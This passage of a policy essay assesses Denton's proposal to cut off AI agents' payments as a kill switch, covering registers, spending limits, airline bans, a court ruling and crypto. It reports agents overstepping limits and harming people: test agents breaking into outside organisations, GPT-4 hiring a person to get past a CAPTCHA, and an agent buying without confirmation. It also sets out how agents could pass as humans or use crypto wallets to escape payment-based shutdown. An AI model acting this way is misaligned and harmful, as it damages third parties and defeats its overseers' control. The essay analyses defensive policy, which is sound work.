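3. These institutions can see agents' payments and block them, as they already do with payments that break the rules on money laundering and sanctions.
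4. Regulators can restore access if their fears prove overstated.

If all four are true, withdrawing access to payments would work as a kill switch. Denton considers this valuable because an agent that runs on several companies' computers in different countries may have no other single off switch. Imperfect control would be enough if, as with sanctions, a few large institutions made unwanted behaviour difficult.

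Denton suggests five tools: a compulsory register of the wallets that agents control, tighter management of the APIs agents use, limits on the purpose and size of their payments, a procedure for flagging unusual payments, and powers prepared in advance to cut agents off in high-risk situations. People would keep the freedom they now have over their own accounts, so the financial system would have two tiers. A central bank might hold the emergency powers and a consumer regulator the register, or a new authority might handle everything.

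### Harm without a payment

In July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three other organisations. Cutting off payments would probably not have stopped either company's agents, because agents under test run on computers the developer already owns or rents, and breaking into a system does not require a purchase.

Cutting off an operator's money can be a slow way to stop its agent, even if the operator rents its computers. Cloud companies often bill business customers monthly, so an agent could run for weeks after its operator's card stopped working. The cloud company could shut the agent down in minutes. An agent that has broken into other people's computers may not need to rent any.

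The first premise is stronger for harm that depends on buying things. Denton gives the example of GPT-4, which in 2023 hired a person through the website Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. An agent would need a steady supply of money to do this ten thousand times or to rent servers for thousands of copies of itself.

### Agents that pay as their owners

When an agent uses its owner's login and saved card, the card issuer can block the payment but, as with the €1,900 toner order, cannot reliably tell that software made it. Denton mentions a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him to confirm. The payment presumably looked to his bank like any other grocery order.

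Other businesses also have difficulty telling who is behind a transaction. Biometric Update recounts a vendor's hypothetical case in which a household's agent redeems 120,000 of a traveller's frequent-flyer miles overnight. The airline knows that somebody used her login, but not whether her husband had asked the agent about a flight or a thief had hijacked the account. The same vendor cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of IT and security professionals could not tell an AI's actions from a person's.

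Denton's two tiers could make the problem worse. If registered wallets have caps and extra checks but people's accounts do not, an operator can avoid both by passing the agent off as a person, which would leave honest operators worse off than dishonest ones.

A bank can freeze the operator's account even if it never recognises the agent, but this also blocks the operator's own payments.

| Denton's tool | Registered agent | Agent using its owner's login | Agent with its own crypto wallet |
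|---|---|---|---|
| Register of agents' wallets | Lists the agent | Does not list it | Lists it only if the operator reports it |
| API management | Restricts its requests | Misses it if it uses the ordinary website | Works only at exchanges and other companies |
| Limits on purpose and amount | Apply to the agent | Only the owner's own limits apply | Apply only if the wallet has them |
| Flagging unusual payments | Compares them with the agent's record | Compares them with the owner's habits | Analysts can see the payments, but not who made them |
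| Power to cut agents off | Stops the agent alone | Stops the owner as well | Stops exchange accounts and some stablecoins |

### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants, browsers and business software. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven published a stable program name and a range of network addresses, which a website can use to check whether a visitor is that agent. Six used program names like Chrome's and home or local network addresses, so their visits resembled a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests.

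The researchers used public information up to the end of 2025 and did not test how the agents behaved, so some agents may identify themselves even though this is not publicly documented. They invited the companies to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

In March 2026 Google added an entry for its agent to its public list of programs that fetch web pages for users, according to PPC Land. But a commercial study by D3 Research, covered by eCommerceNews, found that 95.8% of 2,175 known agents gave websites nothing beyond a name to verify their identity. The study also counted services that only collect content, so its figure is not directly comparable with the Index's.

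Both counts cover visits to websites, not payments. An agent that hides from a shop could still pay with a token that the card issuer recognises, but an agent that imitates a person while shopping will more likely pay as a person would.

Agents do not seem to be paying for much yet. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, and AI agents placed 500 of the food orders and booked four of the rides, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. That is about one in 635,000. The true share may be higher, because Uber can count only the agents it recognises. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an IMF staff note by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), also describes adoption as at an early stage. It lists agent identities and programmable payment controls as possible safeguards, but does not recommend a particular policy.

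### United's ban and Delta's permission

Some businesses have made rules for agents without waiting for a common way to identify them. United Airlines announced one of the strictest on 11 November 2026. According to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*, agents now need prior written permission to use United's website or app, even if a traveller has shared her login. The ban also covers bookings through travel agencies and agents that work under a traveller's supervision. United says it will cancel such bookings without notice, except those made before the ban. It has not announced any authorised agents. Small (2026), in *United Is Banning AI Agents From Booking Flights*, reports that agents may still browse United's website for fares, but the terms Travel Noire describes seem to forbid this without permission.

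United's stated reasons for banning AI agents from booking flights are security and federal rules. At check-in, for example, a passenger must confirm that her bags contain no explosives, and United says only a human can do so. The airline also has commercial reasons. In CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt says the airline does not want another powerful intermediary, or the cost of a surge in automated fare searches. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has also said he does not want to create another middleman.

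Delta lets agents book through a customer's own account and holds the customer responsible for overseeing them, Biometric Update reports. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, sounds more cautious in an interview covered in Shaikh's *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*. He says Delta has the tools to identify agents, that their numbers are still modest, and that the airline will allow only what it knows the customer wants. His example is checking in for a flight, the same task United uses to show why agents are unsuitable.

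Retailers are just as divided. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, while Walmart has partnered with it, according to The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*.

United can enforce its ban only against agents it detects. An undetected agent can still book a seat, though its user risks losing the ticket later, while a traveller who asks United for permission may have to stop using her agent. Delta's rule depends less on detection, because the customer is responsible whether or not the airline notices the agent.

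US hacking law may not help a business that wants agents to identify themselves. Amazon sued Perplexity over a shopping agent that did not identify itself and won a court order in March 2026, but an appeals court overturned the order in August. The appeals court found that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, because the agent worked through a browser on the customer's own machine, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person" under the statute. In September, the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

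The decision is narrow and might not protect a company whose own servers connect directly to the shop. Amazon can also still set terms of service and sue for breach of contract. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) advises retailers to explicitly prohibit unwanted agents in their terms and to improve their bot detection. Detection is more practical for a shop with thousands of small customers, since few overspends or unwanted bookings justify a lawsuit.

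### Crypto wallets outside regulated firms

The second premise, that money moves through a few institutions, is weakest for cryptocurrency. Any program, including an agent that has escaped its operator's control, can create a wallet by generating a key pair, without opening an account or showing a passport. An ordinary blockchain payment doesn't show whether a person or a program holds the key.

Denton argues that people still pay for most goods and labour in ordinary money, so an agent with crypto usually depends on a company to convert it. He also expects even decentralised networks to come to rely on a few large exchanges and stablecoin companies, because complex systems tend to concentrate.

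Cryptocurrency exchanges in most large economies have to identify their customers. This gives investigators a name when somebody converts coins into euros, although the name may belong to someone the real owner paid to open the account. An exchange in a country with weak rules may not ask for a name. Stablecoin companies can freeze coins, but no company can do the same for bitcoin.

How well these controls work depends on what the agent buys. An agent that holds stablecoins needs someone to convert them before it can order €480 of toner from an ordinary supplier. But it can buy data or computing time directly from a seller that accepts stablecoins through x402. If it also earns stablecoins by selling services, it can earn and spend money without using an exchange. This part of the economy is still small, but it includes computing time, which an agent that copies itself would need most.

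Denton accepts that crypto may require new methods, such as identity systems without a central issuer or compliance rules written into smart contracts. These would work where a seller insists on them, but a seller that profits from anonymous customers has little reason to insist.

### A duty to register, or a reason to

A government could make registration compulsory, as China intends to do with its identity codes, or voluntary, as in Estonia's bill. If registration is compulsory, the authorities can punish an unregistered operator before its agent harms anyone. They can also order banks to refuse unregistered agents, but banks can do this only when they can tell that they are dealing with one.

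The difficulty of finding unregistered agents also affects the size of the fine. Suppose that registration costs the small firm €60 a year in fees and paperwork (the figures are illustrative). A fine gives the firm a financial reason to register only if

*q × F > €60*,

where *q* is the chance that the authorities find an unregistered agent in a given year and *F* is the fine. If they find one in 100, the fine has to exceed €6,000, which is harsh for a firm whose agent mostly buys paper. The law would also need a definition of "agent" clear enough for the owner to know whether her stock-counting program is one.

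If registration brings a benefit, operators have to show their registration to claim it, so nobody needs to find the unregistered agents. For example, a bank could offer to cover anything a registered agent spends above its €500 limit. An operator with a 5% chance each year of losing €1,400 to an overspend would gain €70 on average from this offer, more than the €60 cost of registering. The bank can afford the offer because it enforces the limit itself and can prevent most overspends. It should not cover every kind of mistake, though, or operators would have less reason to supervise their agents.

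Verified agents might also get better access. Boris Kreiman, whose company builds agent technology, argues that blanket bans push people towards sharing passwords with less reputable services. In O'Connell's *United is the first airline to ban bookings from Meta's AI agent*, he proposes that airlines create an official route for verified agents, which could search for fares but would need the customer's approval to buy. He would profit from such a route, but there is a precedent in banking. Many financial apps once logged in with their customers' bank passwords. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, apps that read accounts or start payments must be authorised or registered and identify themselves to the bank. In return, the bank must give them access if the customer consents.

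That exchange would suit agents better than a duty or an incentive alone. The operator accepts registration and a spending limit, and the shop or bank gives up the right to refuse the agent merely because it is software. If businesses kept that right, the owner could register her agent and United could still refuse to sell it a ticket. Incentives can also become a duty without any law. If every large shop refused unregistered agents, operators would effectively have to register.

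Denton's fourth premise, that access can be restored, holds for a single agent, because its card issuer can reactivate a suspended token quickly. A compulsory register would be harder to undo, because the issuers that run it would rely on the fees and other authorities might find uses for the records. Cutting off agents also becomes more expensive as businesses come to depend on them. It would therefore be sensible to test a small scheme now, while agents make few payments and a mistake would affect few people.

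### Careful, careless and criminal operators

The scheme would restrain careful operators most. The small firm's owner would register, keep the limit at €500 and answer the bank's questions. She would also benefit, because even careful operators can have faulty agents, and a registered agent is easier to stop without freezing the firm's account. But she was already the least likely to cause serious harm, so a regulator should not judge the scheme by how many operators like her join.

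Payment controls are likely to achieve the most with careless operators, who do not mean to hide their agents. They share a password because it is quick, and few will read about a register. It would be more effective to require the companies that sell agents to register each one during set-up and give it a separate payment token and a low limit. Nearly all the agents in the Index rely on models from three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, and well-known companies sell most of these agents, so a regulator could reach many careless operators through a modest number of firms. However, Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms generally leave disclosure to their customers. This requirement would also miss anyone who builds an agent from free software and gives it a personal card. An ordinary limit on that card would still cap the loss, whether or not the bank knows that an agent is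 using it.

Criminals can avoid the register with a borrowed login, a self-held wallet or an account abroad, or join it through a front company. Denton models his idea on the rules against money laundering. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That figure is old and does not count crimes that the rules deterred, but it makes a dependable kill switch seem unlikely. Payment controls can still hinder criminals, especially when an agent has to buy from ordinary shops or its operator wants to convert a large sum into euros. They offer almost no protection against an agent that steals a competitor's files using a computer its operator has already paid for.
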